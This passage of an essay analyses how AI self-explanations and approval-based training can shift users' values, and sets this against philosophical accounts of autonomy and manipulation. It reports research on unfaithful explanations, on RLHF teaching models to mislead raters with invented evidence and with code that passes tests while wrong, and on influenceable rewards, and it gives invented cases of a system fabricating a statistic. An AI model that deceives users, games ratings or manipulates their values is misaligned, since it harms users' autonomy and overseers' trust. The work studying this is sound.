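For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% adds 6 of the 20 missing percentage points, which counts as a 30% gain. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. So self-explanations contain some information about the systems that give them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that self-explanations also help human readers predict a model's behaviour, and make those readers more confident.

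But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong after reading them. One of these concerned a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that one shouldn't actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. One pair of answers isn't enough to show what drove either model, but neither applied a principle of non-intervention consistently.

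### When the argument is sound anyway

Someone who read GPT-5.2's first answer might adopt the principle of non-intervention, which many thoughtful people hold. If the argument for the principle is good, it may not seem to matter that the model didn't follow the principle itself.

In the care example, suppose the system recommends residential care because the woman mentioned her doctor's opinion, but tells her, "A broken hip would limit your freedom more than moving would." She can assess that argument for herself, and it may be sound, but she has lost the chance to respond to the real reason for the recommendation. If she fits handrails and starts wearing a fall alarm, the system will still recommend a move, because its advice was never based on the risk of falls. She may also think that her doctor and the system reached the same conclusion independently, when the system was relying on her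 doctor's opinion.

An unfaithful explanation can also give her a one-sided view of the arguments. Suppose there are four good arguments for moving and four for staying. If the system weighed all eight and reports what decided the matter, she learns something about how they balance. If it reached its conclusion in some other way and then looked for support, it could have found three good arguments for either option, and she would find each of them sound. She might lower her weight on independence to 0.4 after assessing every reason she heard, even though the doctor's opinion had determined which reasons she heard.

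We don't usually think that a barrister destroys the jury's autonomy by selecting arguments, because the jury knows that the barrister is arguing for one side and also hears from the other. But a self-explanation is presented as a report of how the system reached its view, so the woman has no reason to discount it or look for the arguments it leaves out. The harm would be smaller if the system offered the same argument as a justification, without suggesting that the argument had led to the recommendation.

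### Training on approval

Training may encourage a system to give convincing reasons for a conclusion it reached in some other way. A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. They then adjust the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers want correct and helpful answers, but this process rewards answers that seem correct and helpful to the raters. If raters can't tell a convincing mistake from a correct answer, the process rewards both equally.

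*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models.

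| Task | Rise in human approval | Rise in wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 24.1 points, from 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 23.5 points, from 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. Wen and colleagues found that the question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and make consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model had learned to write programs that were harder to read and passed people's simple tests despite being wrong.

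In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found serious faults. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could score arguments only on whether they sounded plausible. The question-answering model was given extracts that were too short to settle the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. They argue that faults like these may account for much of the original result.

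They repeated the training for stories with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. They didn't repeat the human judgements or the other two experiments, so they haven't shown whether the repaired system was any better at misleading people. Still, Wen's experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary training.

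Together, the two studies suggest that training favors persuasion most when the reward can't track the truth. The repair worked because the stories contained the answers. Developers could make a similar repair for claims about falls by giving raters the statistics. They can't do the same for the claim that safety should come first, because no document contains the correct weight to give this woman's independence. A rater can only judge whether the argument seems good, roughly as the faulty reward model did.

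Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and point out that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, whereas users judge answers that have already affected them. Sharma and colleagues analysed Claude conversations and found that users gave above-average ratings to those in which they handed over their moral judgement.

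Training can also reward a system for using an influence but not for disclosing it. According to Young, Anthropic's researchers found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hints less than 2% of the time.

### Gaining approval by changing the person

Suppose developers score the care-planning system by how satisfied the woman is afterwards. For simplicity, her satisfaction equals the total for the option she chooses, calculated with the weights she has by then. With her original weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the system can score at most 7.0, by recommending home care. But if its explanation moves her weights to 0.3 and 0.7, she chooses residential care and the system scores 7.2, even though residential care is worth only 5.4 by her original weights.

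The incentive doesn't favour residential care in particular. If *w* is her final weight on independence, the system's score is the larger of 4 + 5*w* and 9 − 6*w*:

| Final weight on independence | Her choice | Score by her final weights | Score by her original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | residential | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | residential | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| 5/11 (about 0.45) | tie | 6.3 | 7.0 or 5.4 |
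| 0.6 | home | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | home | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| 1 | home | 9.0 | 7.0 |

The score is lowest when she is torn between the options and highest when she cares about only one thing. To beat 7.0 by promoting residential care, the system would have to push her weight on independence below one third. Raising it to 0.9 would give a higher score, and she would stay at home as she had always wanted, no worse off by her original weights. But she would now care very little about safety, and might refuse a handrail that she would once have welcomed.

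If explanations that make people one-sided tend to precede high ratings, training will make them more common, even if the system has no plan to manipulate her. It's unclear how strong this effect would be in practice, because real satisfaction also depends on how the choice turns out, and she may be less satisfied if she ignores safety and falls.

### Rewards that a system can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a general account of this problem. Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function assigns the result a number. The system's objective is to maximize the sum of these rewards.

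A fixed function can't represent a woman whose weights change along the way. Carroll and colleagues therefore add her cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their model has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, *s*
- the possible cognitive states of the person, θ
- the actions available to the system, *a*
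- the probabilities of the next *s* and θ, given the current ones and the system's action
- a separate reward function, *R*θ, for each cognitive state

In the care example, θ is the weight she puts on independence. Moving to residential care is worth 5.4 under the reward function she has when θ is 0.6, and 7.2 under the one she has when θ is 0.3. The model doesn't specify which figure should count. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

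A developer then has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each step. One option is to use the person's cognitive state at the time, as a recommendation feed does when it counts each click as it happens. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with a man called Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The first time the system shows him conspiracy content, he hates it, and the reward is −100. Seeing it changes him, and each later showing earns +100. The total is zero after two steps, and from the third step onwards the system earns more by converting him than by leaving him alone.

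A more general proof covers simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If her changed self would give higher average rewards in the long run than her original self ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change her.

Limiting the system to short-term goals only partly helps. It removes the incentive to pursue slow changes, but it can also make the system ignore the later harms of quick ones. For example, a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait loses the user's trust later.

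### Initial values, final values or both

The developer could instead judge everything by the values the person had at the start, or by those she has at the end. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF closest to judging by the final values, because people rate an answer after reading it. A more cautious rule would allow an influence only if the result is good by both her initial and her final values. In the care example, the developer would use each of the three rules to compare leaving her weights alone with persuading her to move.

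| Rule | Left alone, she chooses home care | Persuaded, she chooses residential care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial values | 7.0 | 5.4 | don't persuade |
| Final values | 7.0 | 7.2 | persuade |
| Approval by both | the starting point | rejected by her initial values | don't persuade |

Judging by final values lets the system influence the standard it is judged by. Judging by initial values avoids that, but it gives the system a reason to stop her from changing her mind. If she talks to a friend in a residential home and her weight on independence falls to 0.3, she will move, and by her initial values her result drops from 7.0 to 5.4. A system that maximises her initial values would do better by discouraging the visit. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe a case in which judging by initial values gives the system a reason to change someone. Derek longs to be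 a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial values would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him in that life even though he hated it.

Requiring approval under both sets of weights blocks the persuasive explanation and can also block lock-in. Suppose she would have changed her mind without the system and moved. Her final weights would then rate residential care at 7.2 and home care at only 5.5, so a system that had kept her at home would not be approved under them.

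The closest rule in Carroll and colleagues is stricter. They call a system's behaviour unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Suppose she would stay at home if the system did nothing, and conversation could lead her to any weighting of safety against independence, from 0 to 1. Residential care fails because she would reject it if she came to care only about independence. A fall alarm that raises the safety of home care from 4 to 6 without reducing her independence passes, because home care with the alarm is at least as good under every weighting. The system could therefore still make useful suggestions, but only if they reduced neither her safety nor her independence.

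Moral learning often involves a sacrifice. For example, a man might ring for his live-in carer several times a night over trivial things, giving no weight to her sleep, until an explanation makes him see that her rest matters and he stops. By his initial values, he has given up a convenience for nothing. Requiring approval by both his initial and later values would therefore forbid the explanation, even though most people would think it had improved him.

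The figures could be the same in his case as in the woman's, with the result scoring lower by the old values and higher by the new ones. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob: a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome. Telling the cases apart therefore requires a standard for judging how a value changed, such as those that philosophers of autonomy have proposed.

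The man might also have wanted all along to become more considerate, in which case his initial values would in a sense support the explanation. The model can't directly represent such a wish, because its reward functions evaluate actions and their results, not changes in values. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a way to evaluate those changes.

They compare eight objectives in all and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The cautious ones also need a definition of doing nothing, which is difficult when a user has asked the system for advice. If the woman asks which option is better, the system's refusal to answer may also affect her choice.

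### False reasons

A system's false reasons matter only if people accept them. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do. In the study, 589 people each rated how true 20 news headlines seemed, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and they could revise their answer. Some people received only these verdicts, and others also received explanations by the language model GPT-3. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback. When the feedback was deceptive, the system called a true headline false or a false one true, and any explanation argued for the wrong verdict.

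A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They hadn't planned this comparison, and it doesn't establish that lies are inherently more persuasive. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If people's initial ratings usually leaned toward the correct answer, deceptive explanations had more room to change them.

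People found explanations less credible when the reasoning didn't support the conclusion. But a reader who checks only the logic will accept a valid argument that starts from a false claim. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by false verdicts, but not by the explanations that accompanied them.

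*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied explanations designed to make an AI system's wrong answers convincing. The more than 200 participants trusted these answers almost as much as correct ones.

These results concern beliefs about news and trust in answers. The researchers did not ask people how they weighed competing values, so any effect of false reasons on values is an inference. It is plausible because arguments about values often rest on facts. A system might falsely tell the woman that most people who fall at home never live independently again. If she believes it, she may lower home care's score for independence. She may also conclude that she has been careless about safety all her life and start to give safety more weight in every decision. A correction should restore the score, but by then she might have found other reasons for her new priority and keep it.

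## When a changed value is still one's own

The woman might learn that the statistic about falls was false and still put safety first. A critic could object that the system planted this priority, and she could answer that she has thought it over and agrees with it. To settle such disputes, some philosophers look at what she thinks of the value now, others at how she came to hold it, and others at what the system was doing when it influenced her.

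### Standing behind a value

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that people's freedom depends on how they regard their own desires. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be the one that leads to action. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When he takes the drug, he acts against his second-order volition, so his will isn't free.

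Frankfurt was writing about free will, but *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) points out that philosophers often apply his account to autonomy. By this standard, the woman's new weight of 0.4 on independence is her own if she wants to be someone who gives safety that much importance. It isn't her own if she feels that fear has taken over and wishes it influenced her less.

But whatever changes the weight she gives to safety can also change what she wants to be like. Graff mentions the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own because she grew up learning to. Adding a third level of desire doesn't help. Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that higher-order desires can come from indoctrination too. A persuasive justification will often work on both levels at once, because "safety should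 come first at this stage" leads the woman to give safety more weight and gives her a reason to approve of doing so.

Frankfurt accepted that a person's desires are her own if she identifies with them, even if a manipulator gave them to her. He thought that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway. His position is consistent, but it gives us no way to distinguish a good explanation from a bad one that leads her to identify fully with her new desires.

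### How she came by the value

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but has other interests, until her dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Both women now endorse those values equally firmly. If Ann governs her own life and Beth doesn't, the difference must lie in their pasts.

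John Christman proposed a historical test of this kind in 1991, which Mele, in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out before criticising it. In outline, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three things are true:

- She didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
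- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Nobody watches all her values form, so the first condition often depends on its hypothetical half, whether the person would have resisted. Beth presumably would have if she had known about the brainwashers. The other two conditions cover cases where an influencer also disables his victim's resistance, for instance by keeping her too frightened to think.

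Resisting a value at first doesn't always mean that it won't become one's own. A child may fight every piano lesson and grow up to love music. Christman later focused on whether a person would feel alienated from a value when she reflected on how she had acquired it. The grown pianist probably wouldn't feel alienated from her love of music. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) examines this version of Christman's view.

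But the woman's reaction may depend on how someone describes the history to her. She'll probably be untroubled if she hears that a system gave her accurate information about falls, but she may be furious if she hears that a company with empty rooms compared thousands of wordings and kept the one that worked best on people like her. Both descriptions could be true of the same explanation. A defender of the test can insist on a complete description, but then someone has to decide which details belong in it.

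In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman also recognises that an account built on self-reflection seems to demand more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The hypothetical wording is a partial answer, since the woman doesn't need to know where her values came from, as long as she would accept their origin if she knew it. This makes the test easier for her to pass but harder for anyone else to apply. Researchers could approximate it by telling participants exactly how a system had influenced them and then measuring their value weights again.

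Values acquired badly can also become a person's own later. According to *Beyond History*, Mele argues that full autonomy depends on how a person acquires a value, how she keeps it, and how it affects her behaviour. So the woman who learns that the statistic was false could hold her priority autonomously from then on, provided she was really able to give it up when she reconsidered. She might instead form a value carefully and then lose her freedom to revise it, because a companion system answers every doubt so fluently that she stops having any.

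### Hidden influence

Hyun requires that authentic values have a causal history free of coercion and manipulation. This requirement is of little use without a definition of manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to understand their decision.

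The definition separates manipulation from rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes options. Deception is one form of manipulation. Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who gets a partner to clean the house by falsely saying that the partner's mother is about to visit. Manipulators can also play on emotions or exploit mental shortcuts without lying.

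The definition rests on the view that people stay autonomous under constant influence from others because they can usually notice an influence, think about it and allow for it when they decide. They can't do this when the influence is hidden.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation can be completely open. In one of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing. In another example, Zaire, an online marketer with no plans for children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She understands the targeting better than almost anyone and tries to ignore it, but she still begins to doubt her decision.

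Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim spots it. Whether she was manipulated would then depend on how alert she was. Governments might conclude that they should train the public to be more vigilant instead of restraining manipulators.

Susser and colleagues had already considered open guilt-tripping. They suspect that it is usually a failed attempt at hidden influence, and they treat the attempt at concealment as central. This partly answers the objection about blaming victims, because an attempt can be wrong even if it fails. It works less well for Zaire, because the advertisers made little effort to hide what they were doing and her knowledge didn't protect her.

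Covertness remains a common way to separate manipulation from persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, describes manipulation as often covert, though it also mentions the exploitation of emotional and cognitive weaknesses. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that many AI systems may already be covert simply because people don't understand them. Covertness is also hard to establish, because users who are asked whether they know what a system is doing may be mistaken, and so may its designers. An unfaithful self-explanation makes this harder by leading users to believe they know what the system is doing when they don't.

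### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes a definition that doesn't depend on secrecy. Someone manipulates another person if he

- aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so.

Janice's father chose guilt because it would work. He may sincerely believe that she has good reasons to stay at home, but on Klenk's account he is still manipulating her, because he didn't choose guilt to show her those reasons. Klenk doesn't think such influence is always wrong. Parents often use it on small children, who can't yet follow the reasons. Klenk first called it careless influence, but now speaks of indifference. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" made people think of laziness, whereas manipulators often plan meticulously.

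Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, extends the idea to systems that may have no intentions by considering the function of an influence. A "watch next" button exists to keep people watching, whatever reasons they have to stop. He also describes website software that tests several designs and automatically adopts the most effective one, so the owner may end up with a manipulative design without meaning to trick anybody. Training a chatbot on approval could have the same result if it favours explanations because people like them rather than because they help people see their reasons.

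Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular user. Developers could instruct a copy of the care-planning system to present the considerations most relevant to the woman's choice, including those that favour staying at home. If the copy mentions her neighbours and her garden and the original never does, the original may be indifferent to her reasons. It may also just be bad at explaining, so one such difference wouldn't prove indifference.

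Klenk admits that the account needs a clearer definition of revealing reasons. He also sees a risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative, since language models can produce plausible text without regard for its truth. Calling something manipulative would then no longer distinguish a scam from a careful explanation. We might avoid this by looking at particular systems and what their developers rewarded. Explanations from a system rewarded for accuracy and balance at least have a different function from those of a system rewarded for persuasion.

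A bigger limitation for this question is that Klenk defines manipulative action and says explicitly that he is not defining what it is to be manipulated. An indifferent influencer can happen to give an excellent argument, and the woman can assess it carefully and change her mind for good reasons. The woman's new value may then be her own, even though the influencer acted manipulatively.

### Influence that nobody intended

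Graff thinks that calling social media feeds manipulative is the wrong approach. Standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or an attitude, and it is unclear who has one in the case of a feed. Companies control their public statements too tightly for us to infer what they intend, and it may be that no single employee foresaw the result. Philosophers also disagree about whether algorithms can have intentions.

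Graff therefore focuses on the person being influenced rather than the influencer. On this view, an influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts that person's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. Exposing people to asbestos is wrong in much the same way, even if we can't prove that it caused any particular cancer.

On this account, autonomy requires that a person can act for real reasons and that her decisions cohere with her broader commitments and plans. Both conditions are matters of degree. False claims threaten her ability to act for real reasons, because a falsehood doesn't count in favour of anything. True reasons can also threaten her autonomy, by making her decisions less coherent with her commitments and plans.

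Graff gives the example of Alice, a user who has decided to spend her evenings learning French. Her feed shows her photos of friends at parties until she feels insecure, then an advertisement for concert tickets. She may have a good reason to go to the concert, and one missed evening hardly matters. But if the feed does this every evening, she'll never learn French, and her evenings will no longer reflect a plan of her own. A care-planning system could do something similar by bringing up broken hips whenever the woman sounds tired or frightened, even if everything it tells her is true.

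Requiring coherence still leaves people free to change their values, even though doing so departs from their earlier commitments. Graff allows commitments to change in response to new experiences and insights, and requires only that a person follow up on her decision or knowingly revoke it. Alice revises her own plan to learn French if she thinks about it and drops it, but if she keeps failing to get round to it, her feed has in effect changed the plan without her deciding to.

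Another objection, which Graff takes from Nys and Engelen, is that moods and accidents interfere with people's decisions anyway. Graff replies that algorithms add to the usual risk because they can detect and target individual weaknesses in ways that everyday life doesn't. That added risk seems less certain for explanations than for feeds. The woman asked for help with a decision, so an explanation doesn't pull her away from her plans as an advertisement does, and a good explanation could make her choices more coherent.

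### Changes that nobody notices

Graff's worry about repeated influence is also central to *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), which is about people who use AI to support their decisions. Buijsman and colleagues argue that acting on one's present values is only part of authenticity, because those values may have formed inauthentically. Philosophers disagree about what makes a change in values authentic, but Buijsman and colleagues propose as a basic condition that the person must in principle be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise, she can't judge whether it fits her practical identity, the central commitments through which she sees the world and makes decisions.

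Their main concern is that people may absorb a system's leanings through many small changes without noticing. They cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI, and kept making errors in line with its bias after they stopped using it. They also cite Jakesch and colleagues, whose participants wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from a slanted writing assistant. Afterwards, participants' own opinions tended to match the slant. Only 10% of them noticed the slant when it agreed with their existing opinion, and 30% when it disagreed.

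This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns errors and opinions rather than values, and the medical study included only one later task without AI. Someone who doesn't notice an assistant's slant may still notice that her own view has changed. Buijsman and colleagues postulate that inauthentic values accumulate slowly, but they don't claim that anyone has shown this.

If it does happen, they think it is worse than interference with a single decision. A person may recover a lost skill by working without the AI for a while. A changed value is harder to detect, and anyone who tries to restore the old one has to go against the new one, which by now also feels like her own.

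Awareness can't be the whole test. People often become more patient or cautious over many years without realising it, and we usually still consider these traits their own. The words "in principle" cover such cases, since an old diary or a friend's remark could reveal the change, but the condition then excludes very little. It would be stricter if it required a realistic chance to notice the change in time to reconsider. Even then, the woman could know that she has become more cautious but wrongly attribute the change to her own good sense.

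### Values that can't be judged in advance

Some values are hard to assess until one has them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and becoming one will change what you care about. Vampires may all tell you that they love their new lives, but their judgment reflects the values they gained by becoming vampires. Paul thinks that some real choices, such as having a first child, are similar. In her view, we can't make them in the usual way, by comparing how good each outcome would be for us, but we can base them on whether we want to discover what the new life would be like.

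Moving into a residential home could be such a choice. The woman's score of 3 for independence there is a guess about a life she hasn't lived, and living there for six months might change her weights as well as her scores. Her current values may be too uninformed to determine whether she should move, but she may later approve of the move only because it changed her values. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem when they compared judging an AI system by a person's initial values with judging it by her final ones.

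Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes how people can work towards values they don't yet fully hold. A student takes a music class because she wants to learn to appreciate classical music. She doesn't fully see its value yet, but she has some sense that there is more to hear, and she works towards hearing it. Callard calls her reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a better understanding than she has now. The value she ends up with is her own because she helped to bring it about, even though she couldn't have fully endorsed it at the beginning. The man who kept waking his live-in carer would be aspiring in this sense if he already wanted to become more considerate.

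Aspiration can't be the only legitimate way to acquire a value, since people also come to love children they never planned to have. It is also risky, because an aspiring person knows only roughly what she is aiming for and so relies on others to tell her whether she is getting closer. If the woman tells the system she wants to be more sensible about her age, it can present almost any loss of independence as progress.

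### Four explanations for the same change

The following invented cases all have the same outcome, which makes the differences between these tests easier to see. In each case, the weight the woman gives to independence falls from 0.6 to 0.4, she chooses residential care, and she is content with her new priority. Her system learned to explain itself from users' ratings, and nobody at the company meant to mislead her.

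- She asks what she might have overlooked. The system tells her, truthfully, that her daughter sleeps badly for fear that she'll fall. The woman had thought of her safety as nobody's concern but her own.
- The system gives her three true facts about the dangers of falling. It leaves out equally relevant facts about what people miss when they give up their homes.
- The system tells her that nine in ten people who fall at home never live independently again. It made up the figure.
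- The system argues that a broken hip would limit her freedom more than moving would. The argument is sound, but the recommendation was really due to her doctor's opinion.

In the table, "pass" means that a test gives no reason to doubt that the new value is her own.

| Test | Overlooked fact | One-sided facts | Invented statistic | Sound argument, not the real reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She endorses the value now | pass | pass | pass | pass |
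| She would still accept it if she knew its history | pass | uncertain | probably fail | probably pass |
| Nobody intentionally hid an influence | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The influence wasn't indifferent to her reasons | pass | fail | fail | uncertain |
| She acts for real reasons that fit her commitments | pass | uncertain | fail | pass |
| She can notice that her value has changed | pass | pass | pass | pass |

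The tests give the same result only for the overlooked fact, and even that result depends on how the system uses that fact. If the system kept mentioning her daughter's sleepless nights because making her feel guilty works, it would be acting much like Janice's father.

The invented statistic shows why we can't use intention to decide whether a value is the woman's own. If an employee had planted the figure on purpose, Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation. Because the system made it up, their definition doesn't apply. That difference matters a great deal for blaming the company, but in both cases the woman read the same sentence and changed her weights for the same false reason.

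One-sided facts are the most difficult case. She drew reasonable conclusions from true information, but someone else's ratings determined which information she had. Showing her the missing facts is one way to find out how much the selection mattered. If her weight goes back to 0.6, she had settled on 0.4 only because she hadn't heard the other side. If it stays at 0.4, she has a much stronger claim that it is her own.

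The argument is sound but unfaithful, and it does less damage to her values than one might expect, provided she assessed it herself. She has a false belief about how the system works, and she may trust the system too much next time. But if she learns how it really works, the argument about broken hips is still as good as before. The result would be different if she had accepted the argument mainly because she believed an impartial system had reasoned its way to it.

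Together, the cases favour a historical test that also allows for reconsideration. The best evidence that a changed value is her own would be that she keeps it after learning how she acquired it and what the explanation left out, while she is free to give it up. Endorsing the value now isn't enough, because endorsement is too easy to produce, and noticing the change doesn't tell her whether the reasons behind it were good. Definitions of manipulation are more useful for judging the company than for judging her values.

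### What a transcript can show

Researchers who study real conversations usually can't run such a test. Sharma and colleagues distinguish between a user who gets an AI's help to clarify her own values and one who lets the AI make moral judgements for her. By that standard, probably none of the four explanations would count as seriously distorting the user's value judgements, because she never asks the system to judge for her. The invented statistic might count as distorting her beliefs about reality, but only if the classifier detected that it was false.

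It makes sense to look for delegation because it appears in the transcript, unlike the omitted facts, the doctor's actual influence and the woman's reaction to learning about them. Delegation is also closer to Matheson's idea of mere deference than to authenticity.

Signs that a user later disowned a decision come closer to the historical test, because regret can show that she rejects what led her to it. But she may need to learn what happened before she can regret the decision, and the woman who read three true facts about falls has no particular reason to look for the other facts.

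## How explanations can help people form and correct their values

The woman who read three true facts about falls could have judged them better if the system had also told her what people miss when they give up their homes. An explanation can supply facts like these, and it can also show her a consequence she overlooked or a conflict between two of her opinions. But the benefits need as much scrutiny as the risks, and people's reports that an AI helped them understand something aren't enough to show that it did.

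### What a bare verdict leaves out

Suppose a friend tells you that eating meat is wrong, and you believe her without asking why. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills calls this trusting pure moral testimony. She accepts that you might gain moral knowledge this way, but thinks you would lack moral understanding, which means grasping why the claim is true.

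Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains this grasp as six abilities. The man who kept waking his live-in carer can illustrate them. The moral claim, *p*, is that he shouldn't ring for her at night over trivial things, and the reason, *q*, is that she needs her sleep. A similar claim, *p′*, is that he shouldn't call her on her day off, and its reason, *q′*, is that she needs time with her family. To understand why *p* is true, he has to judge correctly that *q* is the reason and be able to do the following in suitable circumstances.

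| Ability | In the man's case |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of *p* | He sees the point when a friend mentions the carer's sleep |
| Explain *p* in his own words | He can tell his brother why he has stopped ringing |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | He hears that she is exhausted and decides to stop |
| Conclude *p′* from *q′* | He hears that she rarely sees her children and stops calling on her day off |
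| Give *q* as the reason for *p* | Asked why he shouldn't ring, he mentions her sleep and not the risk that she'll resign |
| Give *q′* as the reason for *p′* | Asked why he shouldn't call on her day off, he mentions her family |

A chatbot that said only "Stop ringing at night" might get him to stop, but it wouldn't help him decide whether to ring on her day off. Hills also thinks his action would lack moral worth. She refers to Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. A third shopkeeper might give the right change only because someone told him it was right. Like the man who obeys the chatbot, he may have good motives, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make his action right.

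He can learn about the carer's sleep from a justification, but he can't acquire all six abilities from it. Hills compares moral understanding to know-how, which people usually have to develop through practice. The six abilities therefore also help to distinguish understanding from imitation. Someone who has only memorised a system's argument may seem able to explain a claim and give the reason for it, but a new case would show whether they can apply it.

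### When trust is reasonable and reasons fail

Some people would do better to accept a verdict they don't understand. Hills describes the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When the women he knows call someone sexist and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) makes the more general point that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony doesn't necessarily improve anyone's understanding. Hills herself says that trusting moral testimony is sometimes acceptable, though a virtuous person would rarely do it.

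Peter has good reason to think the women are better judges than he is, but the woman has no comparable reason to trust a care-planning system about how much her independence should count. She therefore needs its reasons partly to decide whether to listen to it.

*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* challenges the assumption that testimony can't be a source of understanding. It distinguishes deferential testimony, where the speaker has done the thinking, from cooperative testimony, where the listener does a significant part of it by drawing on their own background beliefs. If the system tells the woman that her daughter sleeps badly, and she connects this with what she already believes about being a burden on others, she has done some of the thinking herself. Someone who was tired and wanted an answer could defer to the same statement.

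Even careful thought about someone else's reasons may not be enough for moral understanding. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. The man might follow every step of the argument about his carer but not properly appreciate it until he has had a week of broken nights himself. He might also accept the conclusion but feel no inclination to act on it. Hills discusses a similar worry from the philosopher Robert Howell, that moral beliefs accepted on trust can remain cut off from a person's feelings and other beliefs. She replies that beliefs formed in other ways can be isolated too, and that trust could be a first step towards a more integrated view.

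The six abilities are not enough for understanding, because Hills also requires the moral claim to be true. Someone misled by an invented statistic could explain her new priority and apply it consistently without understanding it in Hills's sense. And if no single weight on independence is correct for everyone in the woman's position, the six abilities can show that she uses her standard competently, but not that it is the right one.

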